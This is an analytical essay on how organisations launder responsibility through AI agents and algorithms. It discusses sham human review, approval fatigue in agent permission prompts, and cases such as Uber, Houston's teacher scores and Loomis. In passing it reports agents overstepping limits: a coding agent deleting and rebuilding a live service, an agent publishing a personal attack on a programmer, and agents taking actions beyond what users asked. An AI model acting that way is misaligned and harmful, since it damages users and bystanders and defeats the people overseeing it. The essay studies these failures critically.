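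A responsibility vacuum can form without anyone hiding anything, so it is not laundering by itself. It can become laundering when the organisation presents an approval to a customer as evidence that a person judged the work. The approval is then a sham review, one that exists on paper but whose reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer who approved the work may also end up taking the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She found that responsibility may fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the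 technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Blame can shift to the operator by accident or by design.

A brief on AI agents from George Mason University (2026) cites the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, as an early example. The safety driver was officially supposed to step in, but in practice she was unable to.

In a crumple zone, blame moves onto a person near the machine who could not have prevented the harm, whereas someone who launders agency through a machine moves blame onto the machine. The two can occur together, because the other party in condition 2 may be a person. Suppose a bank gives a reviewer ten seconds to check each of an AI agent's decisions and tells customers that a qualified person approves every one. When a decision goes wrong, the bank blames the reviewer. She is in a crumple zone because she did not have time to catch the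 error. The bank has also laundered its agency, because customers do not learn that it set up a review that could not work.

It can be harder than it looks to tell whether somebody is in a crumple zone. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) discuss an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani say that the engineer took the blame for a failure that no human could have prevented.

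That goes too far, since narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, and they recommend narrow permissions themselves. Their stronger point is that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes did not cover what an agent might decide to do. The engineer was in a crumple zone if somebody else set those permissions or was supposed to extend the rule. If he chose the broad permissions himself, knowing what the agent could do with them, he bears some of the blame, though probably not all.

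Blame can also move to customers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that AI companies put the burden on individual users, for example by warning people that an AI companion is not a real person instead of changing the product. They accept that users are sometimes responsible, as when a lawyer cites false material from an AI system in court. Unlike the safety driver, the lawyer had the means to check. So asking whether the blamed person could have prevented the harm also separates careless users from those blamed for a company's design.

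### Accountability sinks and ethics sinks

Dan Davies, a former investment analyst, introduced the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that breaks the link between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. Complaints then reach no one who can act on them, which harms the people complaining and keeps the organisation from finding out about its mistakes.

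The candid housing manager, who wrote to every tenant to explain why an agent had ranked their letters, included her office's telephone number. Suppose she sends the same letter without the number, and the clerks at the front desk have no power to change the ranking. Every tenant knows who chose the agent and why, but a tenant whose ceiling has just collapsed cannot get anyone to act. She has created an accountability sink without laundering her agency. The confident manager could launder her agency without creating an accountability sink if she took every call herself, with full power to send an inspector, but told each caller that the system had examined his flat.

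So the test for a sink is whether people who know who made a decision, and why, still cannot reach anyone able to change it. A sink can also develop without any one person creating it, as when each new manager of an office adds a rule over twenty years, whereas laundering requires a particular person or organisation to have brought in the other party. A sink is often useful to a launderer, however, because tenants who cannot reach the manager cannot ask her difficult questions.

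*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, by Schmitz and Bryson, describes a similar failure in public offices, the ethics sink. They present the civil service as a bargain in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return bear little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The public can accept this because the officials work under a chain of people, leading up to elected politicians, who can each lose a job or a promotion. A program can lose neither, so if an office treats it as one more official in the chain, responsibility may stop there without anybody noticing.

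Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people design the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They also warn that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Officials who believe that AI is bound to be opaque may buy a system that keeps no proper records when they could have bought a better one.

An ethics sink exists when an office has made no human answerable for the program's part of the work. If the office has made a manager answerable and she tells a complainant that the program decided, she may be laundering her agency. But if sinks are design decisions, a minister who sets up an office with nobody answerable for the program, and later regrets in public that the system left no one in charge, is using the sink the way the toy's maker uses the gap.

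### Blaming the machine

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something outside oneself, often an algorithm. She explained it in a 2018 TED talk. People do this when they get angry at machines for taking jobs, although companies chose to install the machines. They also do it when they excuse their work on a harmful product by saying they were only doing their job.

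Moral outsourcing is a broader idea than laundering. In the jobs example, the company may have said nothing, and the public shifted the blame on its own. In the other example, the worker denies responsibility but has not arranged for anyone to act in their place. Laundering requires the responsible party to have brought in the machine and vouched for it. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask who shifted the blame and whether they did anything beforehand to make that possible.

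Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" contributes much to agency laundering. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step. In Kant's moral philosophy, autonomy is the capacity of a rational being to give itself moral law, and no current AI system has it. Someone who says that an agent "acted autonomously" may mean the engineering sense but leave listeners with the Kantian one. The explanation then sounds complete, although people chose the agent's training, its permissions and the decision to use it. Wasserziehr similarly argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise these systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility.

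This explains how a launderer can meet conditions 3 and 4 with a single word. But using the word "autonomously" does not by itself make a report laundering. An engineer might report that the agent autonomously deleted the customer files, and that he had given it permission to delete files because he did not want to approve each deletion. He has used the word and still accounted for his own decision. Medsker and Virmani recommend something similar, asking for incident reports to specify the human decisions that made the agent's behaviour possible.

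In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark in March 2026, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi argues that granting AI systems legal personhood, even in a limited form, would formalise what he calls "responsibility laundering", letting people say that the bot did it and not them. His example is an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The human behind the agent contacted the programmer anonymously and told him that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

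Schiavi's phrase does not mean quite the same as agency laundering, in which someone who is still responsible hides that fact. If a statute made the agent liable for what it published, its owner could openly cite the law that released him and would not have to hide his part in the affair. The programmer would be left with a defendant that cannot make amends or suffer a penalty. That would be a bad law, but its injustice would be visible and voters could repeal it.

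Legal personhood for AI agents would not necessarily relieve their owners of responsibility. Companies are legal persons, and courts can still hold directors liable for their own wrongdoing. A law could likewise give agents some legal standing without changing their owners' duties. Schiavi is right that the proposal would give people a new excuse, but the strength of that excuse would depend on owners' duties under the law.

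### Bias laundering and masking

Some writers are concerned more with hidden prejudice than with hidden responsibility. Maciej Ceglowski told a conference in 2016 that "machine learning is like money laundering for bias". If the police have patrolled black neighbourhoods more heavily than others, their records will show more crime there. A program trained on those records may recommend still more patrols. Because its arithmetic is neutral, people who do not check where the data came from may conclude that its recommendations are neutral too.

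Rubel and colleagues say that Ceglowski does not spell out what laundering is or why it matters morally, and that their own account is broad enough to include bias laundering. Their account does cover the usual case, in which a police force presents a program as objective and so hides how its own past patrols shaped the results. But bias can also be laundered without agency laundering. A force might use records collected by another body, check them as carefully as anyone could expect, explain its choice in full, and still miss a prejudice in them. The prejudice would pass as neutral calculation, yet the force would have answered for everything it was responsible for. Agency laundering therefore depends on whether somebody's part in the decision is hidden, and not only a slant in the data.

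Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016) use the term "masking" for deliberately using data mining to hide an intention to discriminate. A landlord who does not want tenants of a certain religion might screen applicants by postcode, knowing which postcodes members of that religion live in. Rubel and colleagues say masking can be part of laundering but need not include laundering's other elements, such as crediting the system with morally relevant qualities.

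Masking requires intent, which laundering probably does not. A person can also mask a motive without playing down their part in the decision. The landlord may openly say that he designed the screening and turned the applicant down, and lie only about why. So a judge can ask whether the person admits to making the decision and conceals only the wish to discriminate. If the landlord instead tells the applicant that independent software rejected the application, he is both masking and laundering.

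### When the AI did little or nothing

All of these failures involve a system that did something, but sometimes a company blames AI for an outcome that AI had almost no part in. Suppose a retailer has lost money for two years and dismisses 400 office staff. The chief executive tells the press that AI can now do their work, but the firm has only bought some chatbot subscriptions that hardly anyone uses, and the finance director chose the 400 posts to save money.

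This resembles laundering but fails condition 2, because AI did not help to cause the dismissals. The company is responsible for them, it credits AI with an ability that seems to justify them, and the staff do not hear the real reason. But the committee at Cheese State did meet and vote, even though the chair had fixed the result. The chief executive is more like a chair who says that a committee abolished phlogiston studies when no committee met. Conditions 4 and 5, as Rubel and colleagues define them, also fail because the obscurity has to come partly from the other party's real contribution.

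The public is still misled. The staff may believe that technology made their jobs obsolete, and argue about that instead of about how the company lost its money. The company owes them an account but has given them a false statement about the cause, which makes this case a lie and not laundering.

The difference affects what evidence an investigator should look for. They can test the chief executive's story by finding out whether any AI system was doing the work when the jobs were cut, and who does that work now. In a case of laundering, the same enquiry would help the company by showing that the system really took part, so the investigator would also have to ask why the company set it up as it did.

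Few companies will fall neatly on one side. If AI had replaced 30 of the 400 workers, condition 2 would hold, since a partial cause is enough. A chief executive who credited AI with all 400 dismissals could then be laundering the company's agency. Another company might dismiss people because it expects AI to do their work next year. The cause is then its own forecast, which it should explain. A third might cut staff to pay for computers. It could truthfully say that AI led to the cuts, but most people would take this to mean that AI was doing the work.

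Laundering can still occur when the AI was idle. Medsker and Virmani note that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on people customers never see, such as content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that its AI turned her down, when a contract worker did so on the lender's instructions. Condition 2 can then hold, because the worker is a real party to the decision and the lender has passed him off as an impartial machine. A judge should therefore check whether somebody was doing the work under the AI's name before concluding that nobody else took part.

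### The failures compared

"Yes" to a question below points to the failure in that row. Laundering may be present as well if the five conditions hold.

| Failure | Who described it | What happens to responsibility | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Matthias | Nobody has it, because nobody had enough control | If everyone told the whole truth, would there still be nobody to answer? |
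| Moral crumple zone | Elish | It falls on a person with little control | Was the person taking the blame unable to prevent the harm? |
| Accountability sink | Davies | Complaints cannot reach the people who decide | Do people know who decided and why, but have no way to reach anyone who can change it? |
| Ethics sink | Schmitz and Bryson | It stops at a program that people treat as an official | Had the office made no human answerable for the program's work? |
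| Moral outsourcing | Chowdhury | People place it on technology | Did the blame move without the responsible party bringing in the machine and vouching for it? |
| AI personhood | Schiavi, in Undark | The law gives it to the machine | Did a rule openly release the owner? |
| Bias laundering | Ceglowski | Prejudice passes as neutral calculation | Is only a slant in the data hidden, and nobody's part in the decision? |
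| Masking | Barocas and Selbst | Someone hides an intention to discriminate | Does the person admit to the decision and conceal only the motive? |
| False attribution to AI | No single author | The company keeps it and lies about the cause | Would the same thing have happened without the AI, or anyone working under its name? |

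## How to examine a delegation for laundering

An examiner, such as an auditor, a regulator, a journalist, or a director examining her own company, can turn each of the five conditions into a question and look for the records needed to answer it. She should start from a single decision that affected somebody, because a delegator can account properly for one use of a system and launder its agency through another. For example, Rubel and colleagues reached opposite verdicts on two kinds of prompt that Uber's app sent to drivers.

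Suppose a firm has an AI agent decide which supplier contracts to renew, and a small printing company that lost its contract after nine years wants to know why. The examiner should leave the firm's explanation until last. If she hears it first, she will have nothing to test it against, and she will probably read every document in light of it.

### Step 1: Who answered for the matter before the agent came in?

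The examiner finds out who would have had to explain the loss of the contract if it had happened in the year before the firm adopted the agent. At this firm it was the purchasing manager, who signed the renewals and took the suppliers' calls. Old decision letters, job descriptions and the list of signing limits will usually show who was responsible. The examiner also asks for any document that moved the duty to somebody else when the agent arrived. If no such document exists, the duty is still the manager's.

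An examiner who starts from the current organisation chart can easily go wrong, because the firm may have redrawn it when it adopted the agent. The "AI lead" now listed beside purchasing may look after the software and never have dealt with a supplier.

Sometimes nobody did the work before. If the firm never screened its suppliers' social media accounts and now has an agent do it, whoever decided to start has to answer for the screening. The examiner should also note who is entitled to ask for reasons. After nine years the printer has a fair claim to them, but a competitor who is just curious probably does not.

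### Step 2: What does the agent do, and what could somebody have checked?

Product descriptions are a poor guide to what an agent does. An agent sold as an assistant may be cancelling contracts on its own because someone enabled a setting. The examiner asks for the instructions people gave the agent, with their dates, and for its permissions and the log of its actions. She then traces the printer's contract through these records from start to finish. For decisions about individuals, the organisation's impact assessment may be a quicker source. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), the assessment should record how far humans take part in a decision and at what stage.

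She then works out what the firm could have checked when it used the result. She asks how long a person would take to confirm a decision from the file, how many staff hours the firm had, whether it could have tried the agent on last year's renewals, and whether the vendor offered a setting that stored reasons. Tomašev and colleagues suggest also looking at whether anybody could undo what the agent did, since a sent email, unlike a draft, can't be taken back. They also suggest looking at how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

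Asking only whether anyone checked is a mistake because it doesn't distinguish a manager who had no means of checking from one who had time to check and did not bother. The two have very different things to explain.

### Step 3: What has the delegator said or implied about the agent?

The examiner collects letters to suppliers, web pages, call-centre scripts, press statements and the slides that managers showed the board. Beside each claim about the agent, she writes the evidence the firm held on the day it made the claim. If the firm told suppliers in March that its agent was objective but first tested it in June, it had no grounds for the claim in March, however well the test went. She does the same for claims about human reviewers, because the firm may be vouching for them too.

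An examiner should look for true statements that mislead as well as false ones. For example, the firm might truthfully write that its system weighs forty factors, and the printer might wrongly assume that the quality of its printing was one of them. She should also not attribute the vendor's claims to the firm unless she finds that the firm repeated them.

### Step 4: What would an outsider wrongly believe about who decided?

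The examiner can easily test whether the letters the printer received hide who made the decision. She gives them, in the order they arrived, to five or six people who know nothing about the case, and asks them who made the decision and whom they would ask for the reasons. If they name the software, the letters have hidden the purchasing manager's part, since the examiner already knows that he or she chose price as the only measure. Five or six readers are a small sample, but by this stage the examiner knows too much to read the letters as the printer did.

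Old complaints can also show whether the people affected knew that someone had made a choice. If thirty suppliers disputed their scores and none asked why the firm scored them on price alone, they probably did not know that anyone had chosen that criterion.

A wrong belief counts only if it concerns the delegator's part in the decision. The printer's suspicion that a rival bribed somebody may be mistaken, but it has no bearing on laundering. The examiner should not be satisfied that the facts appear on page 14 of the firm's terms of business, because no supplier will look for them there.

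### Step 5: What account did the delegator give, and are its own reasons in it?

The examiner now asks the purchasing manager why she handed the decision to an agent and why she chose those terms. An adequate answer will include her own choices. Perhaps she had two staff to deal with 900 contracts and orders to cut spending by a tenth, so she bought an agent and told it to rank suppliers by price. A description of how the agent compares prices, however detailed, would leave all of that out. The examiner then looks for the same reasons in documents from before the agent started work, such as the business case, the minutes and the emails to the vendor.

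She also compares this answer with what the printer was told. A frank reply to an examiner doesn't help a supplier who was told only that the system had ranked it low. For decisions about individuals, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to record whether the person asked for a human to intervene or contested the decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. If nobody has complained yet, the examiner can follow the complaint route herself to see where it ends.

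The examiner should not treat an open refusal to discuss the manager's decision as laundering. If any of the five conditions fails, she should write down which, because the delegation may still be careless, unfair or illegal.

### Signs that point each way

| Where to look | Towards laundering | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for adopting the agent | Nobody wrote any down until a complaint arrived | A dated paper gives the aim and names the person who chose |
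| Alternatives | The delegator rejected a product that was easier to check, at a similar price | It accepted some cost or delay so that people could check the work |
| Logs | Somebody switched them off or set a very short deletion period | They cover the decision in question, and somebody has read them |
| Complaints | The agent answers them, or staff can only repeat its output | A named person reads the case and can change the result |
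| Wording | "The system decided", with no person in the sentence | "We chose to use an agent for this because..." |
| Reviewers | They hardly ever reverse anything, and nobody has tested them | Supervisors plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch |

None of these signs is proof, since each could have an innocent explanation. Missing logs are common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did. Most of the others were presumably not hiding anything. Some organisations write impersonal letters about everything, so the examiner should compare the wording with letters from before the organisation used the agent. If the old letters read "I have decided not to renew your contract" and the new ones read "the system did not select your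 contract", the change is worth asking about.

The alternative the delegator rejected probably deserves the most weight. A delegator that turned down a checkable product at the same price gave up the ability to check, and should be able to say what it got in return. A named contact deserves less weight, because a company can print a name at the foot of a letter without giving that person any time to read complaints.

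### Sham review

Claims about human review are the hardest to examine, because a human usually was involved, and the examiner has to find out whether that person had enough time, information and authority for a real review. Regulators use similar tests. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, the test is whether a person can really influence a decision before the organisation applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

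The ICO published the report in March 2026 after engaging with more than 30 employers, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO found evidence that in practice the tools were often making the decisions. In one of its case studies, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

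In that case study, the manager reviews the green candidates properly but rubber-stamps the rejection of the red ones. If an examiner asks whether the employer has human review, the employer will truthfully say yes, and perhaps show her impressive notes on a green candidate. She should ask how the manager reviewed candidates with the complainant's score.

Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, which summarises work by the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes advisers who had the power to override a system's classifications. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from using it. An examiner can ask what happened to the last reviewer who reversed many decisions.

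### How often people approve without reading

Research from 2026 suggests that people approve much of what agents propose without reading it closely. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where an agent asks for permission before it runs a command or opens a file.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% is little evidence of how carefully users review requests, because most commands are harmless. A better measure comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing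 these requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose may do better, but they would have to do much better for their approval to count as a review.

Developers who carefully check the finished work do not seem much less likely to approve an agent's actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say this than those who did not (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, though the difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted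 for how much people used agents. At the least, the fact that an organisation warned its reviewers does not show that they read what they approve.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set their own standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things, and 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask each time. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. An approval in a log is therefore weak evidence that the person wanted the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue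 or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

When a review is inadequate, the designers of the approval request are sometimes responsible, rather than the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the request told the user too little for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code in the script to run.

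An examiner who wants to know whether a review was real should check how long it took. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a flaw which the automatic checks did not catch. The flaw survived in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 the participants rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they dealt with the flaw and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the gap overstates the difference in reading. Confidence hardly differed between the two groups, so an examiner learns very little by asking reviewers how sure they are that the work is right. An examiner learns somewhat more by asking how thoroughly they checked it, since participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of five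 on average when they caught the flaw and at 3.49 when they missed it. But those who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably check more than the others, so the examiner should compare one reviewer's answers about different files rather than compare different reviewers.

### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's AI agent decides 3,000 household claims a day. Each decision goes to one of ten reviewers, who can approve or reverse it before the letter goes out. The reviewers each work seven hours a day, which gives them an average of 84 seconds per claim. Reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, so together they could read 350 claims a day, just under 12% of the total.

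An auditor picks 400 of the agent's decisions at random, before the reviewers have seen them, and reads the files in full. She finds that 16 of them, or 4%, are wrong, which implies about 120 wrong decisions a day. With a sample this size, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 75 to 190. The reviewers reverse six decisions a day, so even if every reversal is correct, about 114 wrong decisions a day reach customers.

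The reviewers have the file and the authority to reverse a decision, but they do not have the time, so the review is a sham. They would catch more errors by reviewing fewer claims. If they read 350 random files a day properly, they would find about 14 errors (4% of 350), more than twice as many as now. Spreading the reviewers over every claim protects customers less, but it allows the insurer to tell customers that a person reviews each decision. The head of claims, who answered for these decisions before the agent came in and still does, may have arranged it that way for this reason, or she may never have done the calculation.

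Reading every file would take 600 hours a day, or about 86 reviewers. She has ten. That may be a sensible choice, since customers would pay for the other 76 through their premiums, but it is hers, and she has to explain it. Whether the insurer launders its agency depends on what it tells customers:

- "A trained specialist reviews every decision." This launders. A customer who reads it will think that somebody weighed her file, and she will dispute the specialist's judgment. She will not ask why the head of claims gave the specialist 84 seconds.
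- "All our decisions are subject to human review." This is vaguer and perhaps literally true, but most readers will come away with the same belief, so it launders too.
- "An AI system decides claims." This says nothing false about reviewers. It does not explain why the insurer chose the system, but a short notice need not contain the whole account. The insurer has not laundered anything if a customer who asks gets the real reasons. It has if she hears only that the system assessed her claim.
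- "An AI system decides claims. Our staff see each decision for about 84 seconds, which is too short to read the file, and we estimate that one decision in 25 is wrong. We work this way to keep premiums down. If you think we got yours wrong, a person will read your whole file." This does not launder, provided that the reason is true and the offer is real.

The reviewers would have to fulfill the last offer within the same 70 hours. If 100 customers a day asked for a full reading, the reviewers would need 20 of those hours, which they could spare. If 500 asked, they would need 100 hours, and the insurer could not carry out the reviews it had promised.

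### The same insurer without an audit

Now suppose the agent decides each claim in a phone call with the customer. When the call ends, it deletes the recording and its notes and stores only "pay" or "refuse". With no record of what was said, the auditor cannot estimate how many decisions are wrong.

The examiner can still reach a finding. Step 1 is unaffected, because the head of claims still has the duty. Step 2 no longer produces an error rate, but it shows that the reviewers see only one word for each claim, so their approval would be a sham even if they had an hour to spend on each. It also leads the examiner to ask who decided to delete the recordings. If a lawyer advised that the company had to, there should be a letter containing that advice. If the vendor offered to store them and the insurer declined, and nobody can give a reason, the head of claims begins to look like the housing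 manager who bought the bare list to keep lawyers away.

Step 3 becomes easier, because the insurer has no way to know whether the agent is accurate and so has no evidence for saying that it is. The examiner can carry out steps 4 and 5 as before, by showing the letters to outsiders and asking for the reasons behind the delegation. She can find that the insurer laundered its agency without knowing whether any claim was handled wrongly. Rubel and colleagues did much the same with the Houston schools, where teachers could not audit the scores that cost them their jobs. But she cannot tell how many customers lost money, so a court or regulator setting compensation will need other evidence.

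### Limits of the procedure

People outside the organisation can rarely complete all five steps. A customer or journalist can collect public statements, test them on outsiders and ask for an account, but probably won't see the agent's instructions or how long the reviewers took. They will then have a list of well-founded questions, which it would be unfair to publish as a finding.

Motives are hard to prove, but the examiner often doesn't need to prove them. Laundering does not seem to require an intention to hide anything, and many delegators fail step 5 by leaving out their own decision. Motive is harder to set aside when a delegator gives a full and plausible account that may not be true. The head of claims says she spread the reviewers over every claim so that no customer would feel ignored, but somebody else remembers her saying it would look good in the brochure. She may well have had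 both reasons. Unless a document settles the question, the examiner should report both explanations and leave it open.

People can also compose a good account afterwards, and anyone who knows what an examiner will ask for can prepare it in advance. A business case with the right date may have been written only to satisfy an examiner. Records that other people hold, such as the vendor's emails, are harder to fake, and so is conduct that required the delegator to give something up. If the head of claims says that she cared about errors, the examiner can ask what she did when she learned there were 120 a day.

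A late account is not always dishonest, since people often put their reasons into words only when asked. They can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. Rubel and colleagues raise this possibility about the judge in the *Loomis* sentencing case, who said that his own view of the defendant had led him to much the same conclusion as a risk-scoring program. He may have been supplying his own reasons for a conclusion that came from the program. If so, he was exaggerating his part in the decision, which is the opposite of laundering.

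## Real cases judged by the procedure

An accusation of laundering would mean little if it applied to every use of a machine. Rubel and colleagues applied their definition to four real cases, none of which involved an AI agent. They concluded that a school district and Facebook had laundered their agency, that a Wisconsin court had not, and that Uber had done so in one of the two respects they considered.

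In 2017 Facebook's advertising system offered reporters from the investigative news organisation ProPublica an antisemitic audience and suggested other categories to enlarge it. Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Sandberg did not mention Facebook's decision to sell advertising through a system that hardly anyone supervised.

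### Uber's goal reminders and surge predictions

Uber's app uses several methods to keep drivers working. It reminds a driver of her own target, for example by telling her she has nearly earned $50 for the shift. It also sends some drivers their next ride request before they have dropped off the current passenger, much as a video site automatically starts the next episode. Critics, including some drivers, call these methods manipulative.

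An Uber spokesperson told the New York Times that the reminders and the early requests were ways to encourage people to drive. Rubel and colleagues therefore find no laundering. Outsiders who read such a reminder would correctly say that Uber wanted the driver to stay on the road, so conditions 4 and 5 fail.

The best reply comes from Rubel and colleagues themselves, who suggest that the app might work on some drivers as a slot machine works on gamblers, until the decision to take another passenger is hardly the driver's own. Uber's part in that decision would then be much larger than it looks, and calling the reminder an encouragement would understate it. They leave this for others to investigate. An examiner could settle much of it by asking what Uber knew. If Uber knew from its own figures that reminders kept exhausted drivers working against their better judgment, the spokesperson's answer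 would no longer be adequate.

The surge predictions look like one more prompt. Uber charges passengers more when many people want rides and few drivers are working, and drivers earn more at those times. The app predicts these periods and urges drivers to work them, on New Year's Eve for instance, but it doesn't guarantee the higher fare. A driver may go to Times Square because the app predicted a surge there, then find ordinary fares.

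Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues reject this explanation. Uber designed the pay system that makes some hours worth more, and it uses surge predictions to bring in drivers, which makes the surge less likely. A prediction is therefore not just a report about the world outside the company, though it sounds like one. Suppose an area needs 200 more drivers, Uber messages 1,000, and 300 come. The higher fare will be gone before the last hundred arrive. Uber knows how many messages it sent and roughly how many drivers usually respond, while the driver knows only that a surge is likely.

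Uber gains from having more drivers in Times Square whether or not they earn the higher fare, so it has an undisclosed reason for sending them the message. This distinguishes Uber's message from other forecasts that become less accurate when people act on them. A radio station that recommends an empty side road may fill it with cars, but nobody accuses the station of hiding its part in the traffic jam, because it doesn't profit when drivers choose that road.

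The evidence for condition 5 is weaker than the argument suggests. Rubel and colleagues claim that Uber blames the market when drivers miss out, but they quote Kalanick's general remark about surge pricing, not a message to a disappointed driver. An examiner following the procedure would want to see what the company told such drivers. The conviction seems right about how Uber arranged things, though its claim about how Uber explained them is less certain. Uber could remove most of the doubt by telling each driver how many others had received the same prediction.

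### Houston's teacher scores

In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set out to improve its teaching by firing its least effective teachers. To identify them, it used EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS that estimates from yearly test results how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress. Over the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers EVAAS rated ineffective left the district, or were "exited" in the district's term.

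SAS kept the program's workings secret, so teachers could not check how it calculated their scores. The district had no procedure for finding clerical or coding errors. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual score even if someone found a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

The district defended EVAAS by saying that it reliably measured pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that a pupil's progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it. They cite the American Statistical Association, which said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores, and that rankings of teachers by these methods are unstable even in the best conditions. They conclude that the district laundered its agency by emphasizing something the program may do well,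 which drew attention away from its decision to fire people over results largely outside their control. The teachers were told that they were ineffective, which the scores could not show.

A defender of the district could say that it hid nothing. Everybody knew it had chosen EVAAS, and it argued for the choice in court and admitted that corrections would cost too much. The candid housing manager escaped a charge of laundering by being equally open about an unverified ranking. A bad reason given openly is still an account, and the teachers could and did attack it.

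This reply weakens the argument about condition 4, because the statisticians' criticism shows that the district used a poor measure, not that it concealed its own role. But the district's figures suggest that the scores do conceal a role. If between a fifth and a quarter of the teachers rated ineffective left, then three or four with the same rating stayed for each one who left. The rating alone therefore can't explain why a particular teacher lost her job. Somebody chose among the low scorers, or set a further rule for choosing, and a teacher who is told only that she was ineffective doesn't learn who did this or why. Some of those who left may have resigned, and the district may have looked at several years of scores, but in either case it could have said so.

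The teachers' union sued. In 2017 the federal court refused to dismiss the claim that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process, and let it go to trial. Rubel and colleagues describe the court as agreeing that the district had violated that right, but the ruling was somewhat narrower. The district settled in October 2017, before a trial took place. It could still measure teachers, but it agreed to stop ending their contracts based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

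### The *Loomis* ruling

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge's pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend from information about friends, family, work, education, drug use, housing and criminal record. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk for both general and violent crime. Northpointe, the program's developer, had made clear that it did not design COMPAS for sentencing, but the judge referred to the scores and gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range.

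The judge said he had also considered the conduct Loomis admitted and his behaviour during an earlier period of supervision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because these independent factors supported it. It also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, that they must weigh all the relevant factors, and that any report including the scores must warn of their limitations.

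Rubel and colleagues find no agency laundering in this case. They accept that COMPAS probably had some influence, and that by using it the trial court implied that it was reliable and fair. But condition 5 fails because the ruling places responsibility for the sentence squarely on the trial judge, who can no longer attribute it to the program.

One weakness in this reasoning is that it relies on two different courts. The question was whether the trial judge had accounted for the sentence he gave, and that depends on what he said, not on rules a higher court later set for other judges. What he said is probably enough, since he told Loomis that he had looked at the scores and named his other reasons. Loomis could dispute every reason except the scores, because their calculation was a trade secret.

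A more worrying reply is that, in later cases, a judge who reads "high risk" at the top of a file will find something in most criminal records to support it, and can then sincerely list those facts as independent factors. The requirement ensures that the judgment contains reasons, but not that those reasons led to the sentence. A court could test this by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score and keeping both versions. If the sentence often rose after a high score while the written reasons stayed the same, the score would be influencing sentences more than the written reasons showed.

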